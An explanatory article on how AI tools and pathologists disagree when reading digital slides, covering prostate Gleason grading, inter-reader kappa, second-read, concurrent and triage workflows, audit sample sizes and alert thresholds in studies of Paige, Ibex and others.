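# Disagreement between AI tools and pathologists in digital pathology

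## How pathologists read slides with AI, and why readers disagree

Digital pathology is the diagnosis of disease from scanned images of tissue, which a pathologist reads on a screen instead of through a microscope. Software can analyse the same images, and several companies sell AI tools that mark suspicious tissue, grade tumours or score stains. The pathologist and the tool sometimes disagree. The tool may have found a small cancer that the pathologist missed, or mistaken inflamed tissue for a tumour. Two competent pathologists would also disagree on some of these cases.

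The prostate is a good organ to start with. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* (Patel, Parwani and Satturwar, 2025) calls it the most mature example of AI use in the pathology of the urinary and genital organs.

### From biopsy to treatment decision

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to adopt. Its *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), which sets the scope for an appraisal of these tools, describes the usual route to a prostate biopsy in England. A man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, first has an MRI scan. If the scan's suspicion rating is 3 or more, doctors offer him a biopsy. The urologist takes thin needle cores from six to eight sites in the prostate and aims up to four cores at any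 lesion the scan showed. A case typically has 12–18 cores, according to *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*.

The cores go straight into formalin, which preserves the cells. Laboratory staff embed them in paraffin wax, cut very thin sections, mount these on glass and stain them, typically with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue and most other material pink. A scanner then photographs the slide in small tiles and stitches them into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan that the pathologist can pan and zoom. One such file is 1 to 3 gigabytes, according to Li (2026) in *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence*. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first whole-slide system for primary diagnosis, the diagnosis that goes into the patient's report.

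The pathologist looks for cancer in the arrangement of the glands and the appearance of the cells, and grades any cancer by its growth pattern. In the Gleason system, pattern 3 has separate glands, pattern 4 has fused or poorly formed ones, and pattern 5 has almost no gland structure left. Patterns 1 and 2 were dropped in 2005, when the International Society of Urological Pathology revised the criteria, according to *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*. The Gleason score is the sum of the most common pattern and the highest other pattern in the biopsy, so it runs from 6 to 10. A 3+4 tumour and a 4+3 tumour both score 7, though pattern 4 makes up most of the 4+3 tumour. The society's five-step Grade Group, introduced in 2014, separates them: Group 1 is 3+3, Group 2 is 3+4, Group 3 is 4+3, Group 4 is a score of 8, and Group 5 is a score of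 9 or 10.

If the diagnosis is unclear from the H&E slide, the pathologist can order immunohistochemistry (IHC), an extra stain in which antibodies mark particular proteins. Benign prostate glands have an outer layer of basal cells that cancerous glands lack, so a stain for basal cells can often show whether a doubtful gland is malignant. The pathologist then authorises the final report, a step called sign-out, and is responsible for the result from then on.

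A team of specialists weighs the grade together with the tumour's stage, the PSA level and the imaging. The options for a localised cancer include surgery, radiotherapy and active surveillance, which means regular tests and no immediate treatment. A difference of one Grade Group can affect the choice between them.

### What the AI tools return

NICE's appraisal covers eight products. To qualify, each has to detect cancer, grade it and measure how much of the core it occupies. The simplest output is a label, suspicious or not suspicious. Most tools also mark the spot that looks malignant (the focus), often with a coloured layer over the image called a heat map. They also give a Gleason score or Grade Group, and measurements such as the tumour's length or the percentage of it in each pattern. Ibex Prostate can also order IHC in advance for a difficult area, and DeepDx Prostate recalculates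 its measurements as the pathologist redraws the tumour's outline. Laboratories differ over whether the pathologist sees these results while reading the case or only after reaching a diagnosis, but NICE expects a pathologist to oversee the final decision either way.

Patel and colleagues report that prostate tools typically have a sensitivity of 97–98% and a specificity of 75–84%. At those rates, a tool misses two or three of every hundred cancers and flags 16 to 25 of every hundred benign samples. Where most samples are benign, a pathologist should therefore expect far more false flags than missed cancers.

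Marking every tumour by hand can take experts weeks or months, so many developers train their models on the diagnosis in each slide's existing report. A whole-slide image can exceed 100,000 pixels in each direction, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*. That is too large for a standard neural network to process at once, so the software cuts the image into small patches. The model learns from these patches through multiple-instance learning, which relies on the fact that a slide with cancer must contain at least one cancerous patch, while a benign slide contains none. Campanella and colleagues applied this technique to prostate cancer, a skin cancer and the spread of breast cancer to lymph nodes, according to *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*.

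The model gives every patch a suspicion score, and the highest-scoring patches determine how it classifies the slide. If those patches score high on a slide that the pathologist reported as benign, training adjusts the model to score similar patches lower. If they score low on a cancer slide, training raises their scores. After thousands of slides, the model gives high scores mostly to patterns found in cancer slides but not in benign ones. Colouring each patch by its score produces a heat map. Newer versions learn a weight for each patch and combine them all instead of picking the top few.

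Such a model is not told where the tumour lies. *Deep learning to assess microsatellite instability directly from histopathological whole slide images* notes that the method can select patches with little or no tumour, so the label on a slide can be right while the marked focus is wrong. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, accept heat maps as an aid to reviewing errors but warn against treating them as faithful explanations. Some developers do have pathologists mark the images. For the tool in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, 27 pathologists annotated 2,115 training images. Either way, the model learns from pathologists' judgements, including those that other pathologists would dispute.

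### How many laboratories use them

AI tools can only read slides that a laboratory has scanned, and most laboratories in the United States do not scan theirs. The College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026) reports a survey of 378 practice leaders in which 26% of practices digitised slides and 15% made primary diagnoses from the images. Roughly 15% of American practices, at most, could therefore use AI in everyday diagnosis. Digital pathology is much more widespread in England, where NICE reports that 25 of 27 pathology networks have begun digital reporting and about 80% of acute and specialist hospital trusts use digital images for primary diagnosis.

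AI itself is less common, and in late 2026 its routine use is patchy. NICE lists five of its eight prostate tools as in use somewhere in the NHS. In NICE's *Response to stakeholder organisation comments on the draft remit and draft scope* (2026), an expert from the Royal College of Pathologists wrote only that some centres were starting to use such tools in clinical practice. There seems to be no good national count, since the Royal College of Pathologists (2026) was still asking its members in March how they use AI. Patel and colleagues name laboratories in Finland and France and at Ohio State University among the adopters, and *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes the Articulate Pro study in English hospitals. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* (Liegertová, Hujová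 and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,892 publications and placed prostate pathology among the uses closest to supervised implementation, which is still short of routine use.

### How often pathologists disagree with one another

Raw percentages of agreement mislead, because two readers who guessed would agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two pathologists each read the same 100 cores:

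| | Pathologist B: cancer | Pathologist B: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist A: cancer | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Pathologist A: benign | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Suppose readers A and B agree on 85 of 100 cores, or 0.85. If A called cancer at random on 40% of cores and B on 45%, they would both say cancer on 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 of the cores and both say benign on 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33, so they would agree on 0.51 by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

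If cancer is rare, both pathologists might call cancer on 5 cores, A alone on 5, B alone on 10, and neither on 80. They still agree on 85 of the 100 cores, but chance agreement rises to 0.78 and kappa falls to 0.32. The same effect appears in real data. In *Towards a New Standard*, two pathologists read images of breast tissue from surgery. They agreed on 97.3% of images about whether a tumour was present, with a kappa of 0.942. They agreed on 98.6% about whether the specimen was suitable, but kappa was only 0.651.

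Pathologists agree closely on whether a prostate biopsy contains cancer, but less on the cancer's grade. In *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists*, six pathologists had a kappa of 0.90 for distinguishing cancer from benign tissue and 0.67 for separating benign tissue, Grade Group 1 and higher grades. They were specialists preparing for a trial, so agreement may well be lower in ordinary practice. In *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer*, which covered biopsy reports for 35,258 Dutch patients from 40 laboratories, over half of the laboratories graded significantly differently from the national mean. The laboratories graded different slides, so differences between their patients could account for some of the variation.

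Disagreement is concentrated at the boundaries between certain grades. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, most discrepancies were between Gleason patterns 3 and 4 or between patterns 4 and 5, and kappa within the groups of pathologists ranged from 0.23 to 1.00. The pathologists could already see a Gleason score for each image, which probably raised their agreement.

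Kappas for AI need to be interpreted with the same care. Patel and colleagues cite values of about 0.862 to 0.868 between algorithms and experts in PANDA, an international contest in prostate grading. Those kappas are quadratically weighted, so the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its distance, and a gap of four Grade Groups is penalized sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Kappa can therefore be high even when there are many one-step disagreements. Patel and colleagues also state that 13–14% of PANDA cases ended in clinically meaningful disagreement. Subtracting the two kappas from 1 gives the same range, so the percentage may come from misreading kappa as the share of cases in agreement.

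### Where a disagreement comes from, and what can settle it

A pathologist and an AI tool may differ because one of them made a mistake, because the case falls where the diagnostic category has no sharp boundary, or because the image or tissue is too poor to support an answer. The cause of the disagreement affects what can serve as the reference diagnosis, which is the answer treated as correct when measuring accuracy.

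*A Systematic Analysis of Discordant Diagnoses in Digital Pathology* (Williams, DaCosta and colleagues, 2017) examined disagreements between diagnoses made from glass slides and those made from scans. Of 8,069 comparisons in 23 studies, 335 (about 4%) differed, and three pathologists classified these on a Royal College of Pathologists scale. They judged 21 to be errors that would be surprising from any pathologist, and 139 to be clear errors of a kind that a few pathologists will always make. Another 169, about half of the total, were cases where readers are known to vary widely. The proportions could be quite different for AI, since models have other weaknesses, such as the rare cancer types (foamy gland adenocarcinoma, for example) and tumour-like artefacts that Patel and colleagues mention.

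Errors about whether cancer is present are the easiest to settle, because pathologists can usually get more evidence from the tissue. IHC can show whether the suspect glands have basal cells. The laboratory can also cut further sections from the same wax block (deeper cuts), which may show more of the suspect area. Arista-Nasr, Martínez-Mijangos and colleagues (2012), in *Atypical Small Acinar Proliferation*, compared the two methods on 30 doubtful prostate biopsies and recommended deeper cuts as a simple, cheap aid for departments without IHC.

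Pathologists use the term atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) for a cluster of small abnormal glands that falls short of a cancer diagnosis. It turns up in about 5% of prostate biopsies, and a repeat biopsy finds cancer in 25–50% of these patients within five years, according to Anbarasan, Raslan and colleagues (2024), in *Prostate cancer detection after atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP)*. Guidelines used to call for an early repeat biopsy, but European advice has softened because recent studies found cancers of Grade Group 2 or higher about as rarely after ASAP as after a negative biopsy. Pathologists can record doubt by diagnosing ASAP, but a tool that returns only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" has no equivalent output.

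Later outcome is an imperfect reference for such cases. *Clinical strategy of repeat biopsy in patients with atypical small acinar proliferation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) identified 212 ASAP patients, but only 102 of them had a follow-up biopsy. A repeat biopsy also samples different tissue, so a cancer found later does not prove that the first focus was malignant.

Grades are even harder to verify. No routine stain distinguishes Gleason pattern 3 from pattern 4. Across many patients, higher grades are associated with worse outcomes, but one man's survival is not enough to determine whether his tumour was Grade Group 2 or 3, particularly after treatment. The reference therefore has to come from expert consensus. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, two specialists set the reference for 150 slides and resolved their differences by discussion. Against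 that reference, the AI found all 109 malignant slides and wrongly flagged 3 of the 41 benign ones, while the consensus of 11 other pathologists missed two malignant slides and wrongly flagged two benign ones. It is reasonable to count these as detection errors. For a borderline grade, however, the same comparison measures only agreement with those two specialists. Another pair might have chosen the neighbouring group, so there is no independent basis for calling either the AI or the pathologist wrong.

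Poor tissue or scans cause disagreements that neither expertise nor a better algorithm can resolve. Prostate cores are thin and tend to curl or break, and scans can have stitching errors or missing areas. Williams and colleagues traced about a tenth of the discordances they reviewed to a small object that the reader could not find on the scan. The studies in their review also often attributed blurred nuclei to poor focus, though most of them scanned at lower magnification than newer studies do. The first remedy is to rescan the slide or look at the glass itself, and the next is to cut a fresh section, which won't help if earlier cuts have used up a small area of abnormal tissue.

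## When the pathologist sees the AI's answer

Whether anyone notices a disagreement depends largely on when the pathologist sees the AI's output. In a second read, the pathologist reaches a diagnosis before opening the output. In a concurrent read, the output is available from the start. In triage, the software sorts the cases before anyone looks at them, and a pathologist may never fully read the ones it clears.

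A slide can have up to three judgements: the pathologist's unaided opinion, the AI's output and the final report. The designs differ in how many of these a laboratory can keep.

| Design | Who judges first | What the laboratory can record | Disagreements that leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second read | Pathologist | Unaided diagnosis, AI output, final diagnosis | Few, if the unaided diagnosis is locked |
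| Concurrent read | AI, or both together | AI output, final diagnosis | Those in which the pathologist came round to the AI's answer while reading |
| Triage | AI | For cleared cases, the AI output alone | Any cleared case that a pathologist would have called cancer |

### What regulators allow Paige Prostate to do

Hospitals have used Paige Prostate, for example, in more than one of these ways. Its detection module marks only the most suspicious spot on a slide, and a separate module grades and measures the tumour.

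The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the detection module in 2021, but only for a second read. According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the software analyses the scan in the background while the pathologist reviews the whole slide. The pathologist switches on the output only after deciding on a diagnosis. A pathologist who has already found cancer does not need to do anything more. If the diagnosis was "no cancer" or "defer" (more information needed) and the software has flagged the slide, it prompts the pathologist to look again, starting at the marked spot. The pathologist can then change the diagnosis, order stains or ask a colleague. The authorised product does not grade or measure tumours.

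This sequence could also affect other products. The FDA used a route for new types of low- to moderate-risk devices, which lets later tools with the same intended use reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent.

Paige Prostate also has the UKCA and CE-IVD marks, which manufacturers need to sell diagnostic products in Britain and the European Union. According to Tempus's *The landmark journey of Paige Prostate*, it is now certified under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation too, the European Union's newer and stricter law on diagnostic tests. In the last phase of Articulate Pro, pathologists at three English hospitals could open the AI's output at any time, and a Dutch trial supplied it at the first assessment, so neither followed the American order.

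Tempus, an American company that sells genetic tests and medical data services, now owns Paige. It announced in August 2025 that it was buying the company for $81.25 million, mostly in its own shares (Tempus, 2025). The American device register still lists Paige Prostate under Paige's name and as in commercial distribution (AccessGUDID, *DEVICE*). *Leica Biosystems Adds Pathology Products to Aperio AI Store* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the scanner maker added the Paige Prostate suite to its online store in September 2026, for research use only and not for use with patients.

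### The second read

In a second-read workflow, the pathologist's first judgement stays on record only if the laboratory stores it. In Articulate Pro, pathologists locked a report in the study's database before they opened the AI output. In the American workflow, the pathologist decides first and can modify the decision afterwards. If the laboratory saves only the final version, the record doesn't show the disagreement, even though the pathologist saw it.

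The American workflow is also lopsided because it prompts a second look only when the software has flagged a slide on which the pathologist found no cancer. It can therefore catch missed cancers, but it does little about cancers diagnosed in error.

A pathologist and the AI can both call a slide suspicious but disagree about where the tumour is. Paige tested the software alone on 311 cancer slides for its FDA application. The software classified nine as benign, and on another eight it flagged the slide but marked the wrong place. A pathologist who had found the real tumour on one of those eight might well count the "suspicious" result as agreement. Agreement can also depend on the scan. When Paige had 36 benign slides scanned on three scanners, the software wrongly flagged six of them at least once, so a pathologist could disagree with the AI on one scan of a slide and agree with it on another.

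In the study behind the authorisation, 16 pathologists, 14 of them generalists, read 527 slides, each first without the AI's output and then immediately again with it. Their average sensitivity rose by 7.3 percentage points, while specificity barely changed. That gain is probably larger than a laboratory would see in ordinary work, because about half of the cancer slides had tumours of 0.5 mm or less and the readers could not use IHC. The study also had no group that read the slides twice without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second reading.

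In the Dutch study *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026), three specialists at two hospitals assessed biopsies from 130 consecutive cases, first alone and then with Paige's suite. Of the 283 entries, 182 contained tumour, and in 30 of those (16.5%) the pathologist gave a different Grade Group with AI than without it. Six of the 30 moved by two groups, and 11 crossed between Group 1 and Group 2. These changes could be counted only because the study recorded the grades given without AI.

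The study suggests that AI may make patient management more accurate, but its reference standard was the unaided read, so it can show that grades changed but not whether they became more accurate. The 30 entries also include only cases where the pathologist had a change of mind. They exclude disagreements where the AI gave a different grade and the pathologist kept the original one.

Even a locked first diagnosis may differ from what the pathologist would have decided in a laboratory without AI. One pathologist in Articulate Pro noticed a tiny focus, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering IHC, but held off because the AI output was coming. The software flagged the focus, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to a Grade Group 1 cancer. The study counts this as a diagnosis that AI changed, but Browning and colleagues report that the pathologist would have ordered IHC if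 there had been no AI output to wait for. A second read can therefore credit the AI with a cancer that the pathologist would have found without it.

### The concurrent read

Second reads are slow. One Articulate Pro hospital gave up on its second-read phase after 11 cases because the data entry and required adjudication took too long. A concurrent read avoids the double work, but the pathologist never forms an unaided opinion to compare with the AI's.

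Suppose two laboratories each report 1,000 cores with the AI output on screen, and in each the final report differs from the output on 20 cores. In the first laboratory, pathologists working alone would have differed from the AI on 25 cores, but they changed their minds on five after seeing its output. In the second, they would have differed on 80 but changed their minds on 60. Both laboratories' records show 980 agreements and 20 disagreements. From these records, no one can tell whether the second laboratory has an excellent AI tool or pathologists who defer to a poor one.

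Showing pathologists the AI's answer can also inflate its measured accuracy. If the final report serves as the reference diagnosis, every AI error that the pathologist accepts counts as correct. At one Articulate Pro hospital, the AI's specificity was 59.0% in the second-read phase and 89.6% in the concurrent phase. Browning and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the small number of benign cases (39 and 67). The share of cancer diagnoses at that hospital was also almost the same with concurrent AI as before AI was introduced, which is some evidence that pathologists were not simply accepting false flags. A concurrent read cannot settle the question, though, because there is no record of what the pathologists would have diagnosed without the AI.

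It also matters whether the pathologist opened the output. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, a plan for their hospital in Utrecht, Flach, Fransen and colleagues (2022) distinguished AI that runs in the background on the whole slide from AI that the pathologist starts on demand for a chosen area. They warned that choosing the area can bias the result. The choice also limits which disagreements can arise, since the software returns nothing for tissue that nobody selected. A laboratory could recover part of the lost sequence of events by logging when the output came on screen and what the draft report contained then.

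#### CONFIDENT P

NICE's *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* criticised the evidence for the tool as mainly retrospective. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the tool on new patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht. The trial, CONFIDENT P, covered 237 slides from 82 patients, and 143 of the slides contained cancer. The hospital assigned patients to reading with or without AI in two-week blocks. Without AI, every case had immunohistochemistry (IHC), as was routine at the hospital. With AI, the pathologists saw the tool's output at their first assessment. IHC was then automatic for any slide on which they saw no cancer and optional for the rest.

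IHC use per detected cancer fell by roughly half with AI. The relative risk was 0.55 by patient (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.72) and 0.41 by slide (0.29 to 0.52). The trial saved 34 stains, or €1,700 at €50 each. Pathologists felt confident or highly confident more often with AI (80% against 56%), but they were no faster. The median slide took 139 seconds with AI and 112 without, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

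The AI probably accounts for only part of the saving. The group without AI stained everything as a matter of policy, and the AI group dropped that policy. The two expert urological pathologists who did all the reading would presumably have skipped some stains on obvious cancers without AI if the hospital had let them. A third group, with no AI and IHC only on request, would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the policy change. Articulate Pro provides some evidence that the AI itself has an effect, since its hospitals already ordered IHC selectively and still ordered less of it with AI. CONFIDENT P was also neither randomised nor blinded, and Paige partly funded it, according to the trial's registration in ISRCTN's *Using artificial intelligence to help doctors and scientists in the lab* (2023).

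The automatic stain on negative slides restores some of the independence that a concurrent read takes away. If the pathologist and the AI both overlook a tumour, the stain can still reveal it. In their 2022 plan, Flach and colleagues wrote that starting without such a safety net seemed too big a step. But when the pathologist and the AI both mistake benign glands for an obvious cancer, there may be no stain to reveal the error. According to the registration, the trial's design could not measure specificity.

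CONFIDENT P's registration also included a plan to run the software afterwards on the slides from the blocks without AI. The AI cannot have influenced the pathologists' diagnoses of those slides. Any laboratory that uses a concurrent read could make the same kind of comparison by hiding the AI's output on a random sample of cases until the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis.

### Triage

Triage could save more time than either of the other designs, because pathologists would skip some slides. da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked for Paige, explored the idea in *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, using stored biopsies from 100 consecutive patients in Brazil. They counted the tissue from each sampled region of the prostate as one specimen, which gave 579 usable specimens. Paige Prostate classified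 379 of them as benign and 200 as suspicious. Two of the 379 contained cancer.

The study estimates that the tool would cut diagnostic time by 65.5%. That is exactly the share of specimens the tool called benign, so the estimate seems to assume that every specimen takes equally long to read and that nobody spends any time on those called benign.

Both missed specimens came from patients with other specimens that the software had flagged, so a laboratory that cleared only patients with no flagged specimens would still have read them. A laboratory that cleared specimens individually would have left both unread, including one in which the tumour had grown beyond the prostate, which affects the cancer's stage. Clearing only whole patients is safer but saves less reading, because by the study's figures only 39 of the 100 patients had no flagged specimen. None of the 39 had cancer, but with so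 few patients the confidence interval includes miss rates of up to 9%.

These errors came to light because pathologists had read every specimen. Their consensus differed from the AI output on 42 specimens. The software had flagged 39 that the pathologists called benign. Further sections and IHC showed that 11 of these contained cancer or a lesion that needed follow-up and 27 were benign. The last was a transcription error. The software had called the other three specimens benign when the pathologists had not, and the pathologists were right about two. In live triage, a pathologist would still read the 39 flagged specimens but not the other three, so no disagreement about those three would arise.

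Regulators have rarely let software work without a human reader. UroToday's *Prostate Cancer Diagnostics in the AI Age* reports that only three of the 1,451 AI devices on the FDA's list in December 2025 were meant to work autonomously, all for diabetic eye disease.

#### What cervical screening did first

Laboratories that screen cervical smears faced these choices decades ago. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to examine cells, searches each smear for a few abnormal cells among many thousands of normal ones. Most smears are negative, and abnormal cells are easy to miss. In the United States, press reports in 1987 about laboratories that rushed this work helped bring about the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Its regulations require a laboratory to rescreen at least 10% of the smears that its cytotechnologists have read as negative before reporting those results.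 The sample must include both randomly chosen smears and smears from women at higher risk.

Such a sample is better at measuring a laboratory's quality than at protecting individual patients. If 50 of 10,000 negative smears are really abnormal, a random tenth will contain about five of them. Manufacturers therefore offered computers that could choose what to recheck. PAPNET, which the FDA approved in 1995, effectively added a second read by using a neural network to pick out suspicious cells on smears that a human had already read as negative.

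In 1998 the FDA allowed laboratories to use AutoPap to rank smears before anyone had read them and to set aside up to 25% with no human review. AutoPap also used the ranking to choose which human-read negatives to recheck, instead of choosing them purely at random. The ThinPrep Imaging System, approved in 2003, applied a similar idea within the slide. It shows the cytotechnologist 22 fields of view. The cytotechnologist reviews the full slide only if something in those fields looks abnormal, so most slides contain cells that no human looks at.

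#### Auditing the cleared cases

Once software clears cases without a human read, the laboratory can find missed cancers only by checking a sample or by waiting for patients to return with cancer. The sample has to be large. Suppose that triage software clears 10,000 cases, and pathologists audit 300 of them at random and find no missed cancer. If the software missed cancer in a fraction p of the cases it cleared, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a miss rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the miss rate could therefore still be about 1%, which would mean 100 missed cancers among the 10,000 cases.

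The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases audited. To lower it to 0.1%, or ten missed cancers, pathologists would have to read about 3,000 cleared cases and find no cancer. That is 30% of the reading that triage was supposed to save.

Da Silva and colleagues performed IHC on 113 randomly chosen slides on which the AI and all the pathologists agreed, and found no errors. By the same arithmetic, the agreed diagnosis could still be wrong on up to about 2.7% of such slides. The true uncertainty is greater, because the slides came from only 20 patients and errors may cluster within a patient.

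These limits also hold only if the auditor never overlooks a cancer. If auditors catch only 80% of cancers, the limit for a clean audit of 300 rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Auditors may also read less carefully when they know the software has cleared a slide, so it would be better to mix audit slides, unmarked, into their ordinary work.

An audit that finds misses raises a harder decision about whether to check the remaining cases. Liegertová and colleagues used a language model to screen papers for their review, then checked 439 of the 2,202 papers it had excluded. Nine should have been included, a rate of about 2% (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 3.8%). At the rates in that interval, the 1,763 unchecked exclusions would contain 19 to 67 more mistakes. A literature review can tolerate that, but a laboratory that found nine missed cancers in a sample of that size would probably have to read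 the rest.

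## Which disagreements trigger an alert

Software that compares AI outputs with recorded diagnoses finds more differences than pathologists have time to review, so a laboratory needs a rule for which ones trigger an alert. If the rule is too loose, pathologists spend hours re-examining benign tissue, and if it is too strict, the software does not alert them to some of the cancers it found.

### How an alert rule works

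Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, describe how a breast biopsy tool triggers alerts. The tool is made by Ibex Medical Analytics, which employs several of them. For each patch of a slide, the software estimates the probability of each of 51 tissue types. To score the slide for invasive cancer, it takes each location, adds up the probabilities of the tissue types associated with invasive cancer, averages these totals over a small window and uses the highest average. If the score passes a preset threshold, the slide counts as suspicious. The software then compares this result with the pathologist's diagnosis and raises an alert if the rule covers that combination.

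Maccabi Healthcare Services, the second-largest health provider in Israel, uses this rule:

| Recorded diagnosis | AI suspects invasive cancer | AI suspects only DCIS or ADH | AI suspects neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Invasive cancer alert | In situ alert | No alert |
| DCIS or ADH | Invasive cancer alert | No alert | No alert |
| Invasive cancer | No alert | No alert | No alert |

Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is cancer still confined to the milk ducts. Atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH) is an abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer.

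As in the American workflow for Paige Prostate, the rule triggers an alert only when the AI detects signs of something worse than the pathologist diagnosed. Ibex's prostate tool Galen Second Read, which the FDA (2025) cleared in January 2025, has the same limitation because it analyses only cases that a pathologist has already called benign. Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™*, a copy of the agency's longer decision summary, reports a study in which 12 pathologists read slides with and without the tool. They wrongly called benign slides positive in 100 of 1,127 reads without the tool, and when they used it, all 100 errors remained and they made 36 new ones.

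A rule for grades also needs a minimum difference. The Dutch study of Paige's suite recorded 30 Grade Group changes. A rule that required a gap of two groups would have covered six of them, and a rule limited to changes between Group 1 and Group 2 would have covered 11. A large difference does not always matter most to the patient. Ibex Medical Analytics and Maccabi Healthcare Services (2019) described their breast alerts in terms of clinical importance, with a missed cancer as the example.

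The laboratory must also decide whether an alert applies to a slide or to the whole case. Ibex tested Galen on 347 prostate cases that pathologists had called benign. Its specificity was 91.6% by slide but 46.9% by case, because one false flag on a slide flags the whole case. If every benign slide had an independent 91.6% chance of going unflagged, a nine-slide case would go unflagged about 45% of the time (0.916⁹). A case with 37 slides, the average at one of the study's three sites, would go unflagged about 4% of the time. The gap was smaller for Paige Prostate in Brazil, where da Silva and colleagues found a specificity of 93% by specimen and 78% by patient.

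A case-level alert can also be right by accident. In 156 of the cases that Galen flagged, experts found nothing wrong on the flagged slides. When they checked every slide in 46 of those cases, they found cancer or atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) in two, on slides the software had not flagged. The study counted both as misses, but a laboratory that logged only case-level alerts would have counted them as successes.

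### Ibex's alerts at Maccabi

Maccabi first used Ibex's second read on prostate biopsies. The Times of Israel's *Israeli AI tech to help pathologists detect gastrointestinal cancer* dates that use to 2018. Prostate Cancer News Today's *New AI Algorithm Can Accurately Identify, Grade Prostate Cancer* (2020) describes a study that combined a blinded validation of the prostate algorithm with a deployment. Health Exec's *Prostate algorithm may be ready for routine clinical practice* reports that Ibex sponsored the study, that researchers at UPMC in Pittsburgh led it, and that the algorithm had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 97%. Those figures alone don't determine how many live alerts were right, because that also depends on how many cancers the pathologists had missed.

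The breast tool followed in December 2019. Pathologists diagnosed each biopsy as usual while the software analysed the scans in parallel, and an alert could lead them to amend a report that they had already signed out. Between March 2020 and June 2021 the system processed 5,954 cases, of which 4,485 were benign. It raised these alerts:

| Alert | Recorded diagnosis | Cases | Slides | Share of such slides |
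|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | Benign | 272 | 363 | 4.2% |
| Invasive cancer | DCIS or ADH | 81 | 136 | 15.1% |
| In situ | Benign | 237 | 333 | 3.8% |

Maccabi set the threshold at 95% specificity, aiming to flag the most suspicious 5% of the relevant slides. Sandbank and colleagues compare this to ordinary quality control, in which a laboratory re-reads a fixed share of its cases, except that here the AI picks them. The threshold was therefore based on how much reviewing the laboratory was willing to do. Slides from DCIS and ADH cases were flagged at three times the target rate, presumably because these lesions look more like invasive cancer than benign tissue does.

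On review, 75% of the alerts needed no change to the diagnosis. Most of these came from benign tissue that resembles cancer, such as dead tissue or fat (26% of all alerts), changes like those of a fibroadenoma, a common benign lump (23%), and ordinary overgrowth of the ducts (11%). For the other 25%, pathologists ordered further sections or stains and asked for a third opinion on a few. Some of the extra tests must have confirmed the original diagnosis, so fewer than 25% of the alerts were right.

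Sandbank and colleagues describe four amended reports as examples but do not report how many diagnoses changed. In two, an invasive cancer alert led the pathologist to upgrade a diagnosis of DCIS. One of these patients, a 30-year-old woman, had several areas of invasive cancer that tested strongly positive for HER2, a protein that some breast cancer drugs target. In the other two, an in situ alert led the pathologist to change a benign diagnosis to ADH after deeper cuts and IHC. None of the four reports changed a benign diagnosis to invasive cancer, although invasive cancer alerts on benign diagnoses were the most common kind. There may well have been such changes among the cases the paper does not describe.

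The reviews added about 1% to the pathologists' time, partly because each alert took them straight to the suspicious area. The paper also reports that the live system had a sensitivity of 98.09% for invasive cancer, but this figure comes from comparing the system's results with the sign-out reports, so it excludes cancers that both the pathologist and the AI missed.

Maccabi has since started using the breast tool for primary diagnosis, according to an announcement on PR Newswire, and the software still alerts when its result differs from the pathologist's. If pathologists now see the AI output before they decide, fewer alerts would not necessarily mean fewer errors.

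### Why most alerts are false

Suppose pathologists have called 1,000 cases benign, but ten of them (1%) contain a missed cancer. On average, an AI with 97% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 9.7 of the ten missed cancers and 99 of the 990 truly benign cases. More than nine in ten of these roughly 109 alerts would be false, even though the AI is fairly accurate, because benign cases outnumber missed cancers by 99 to 1.

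The laboratory can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more cancers. The table shows the effect for three invented settings of the same tool, assuming each review takes five minutes.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right alerts | False alerts | Share right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 97% | 9.0 | 29.7 | 23% | 3.2 hours |
| Middle | 97% | 90% | 9.7 | 99.0 | 9% | 9.1 hours |
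| Low | 99% | 80% | 9.9 | 198.0 | 5% | 17.3 hours |

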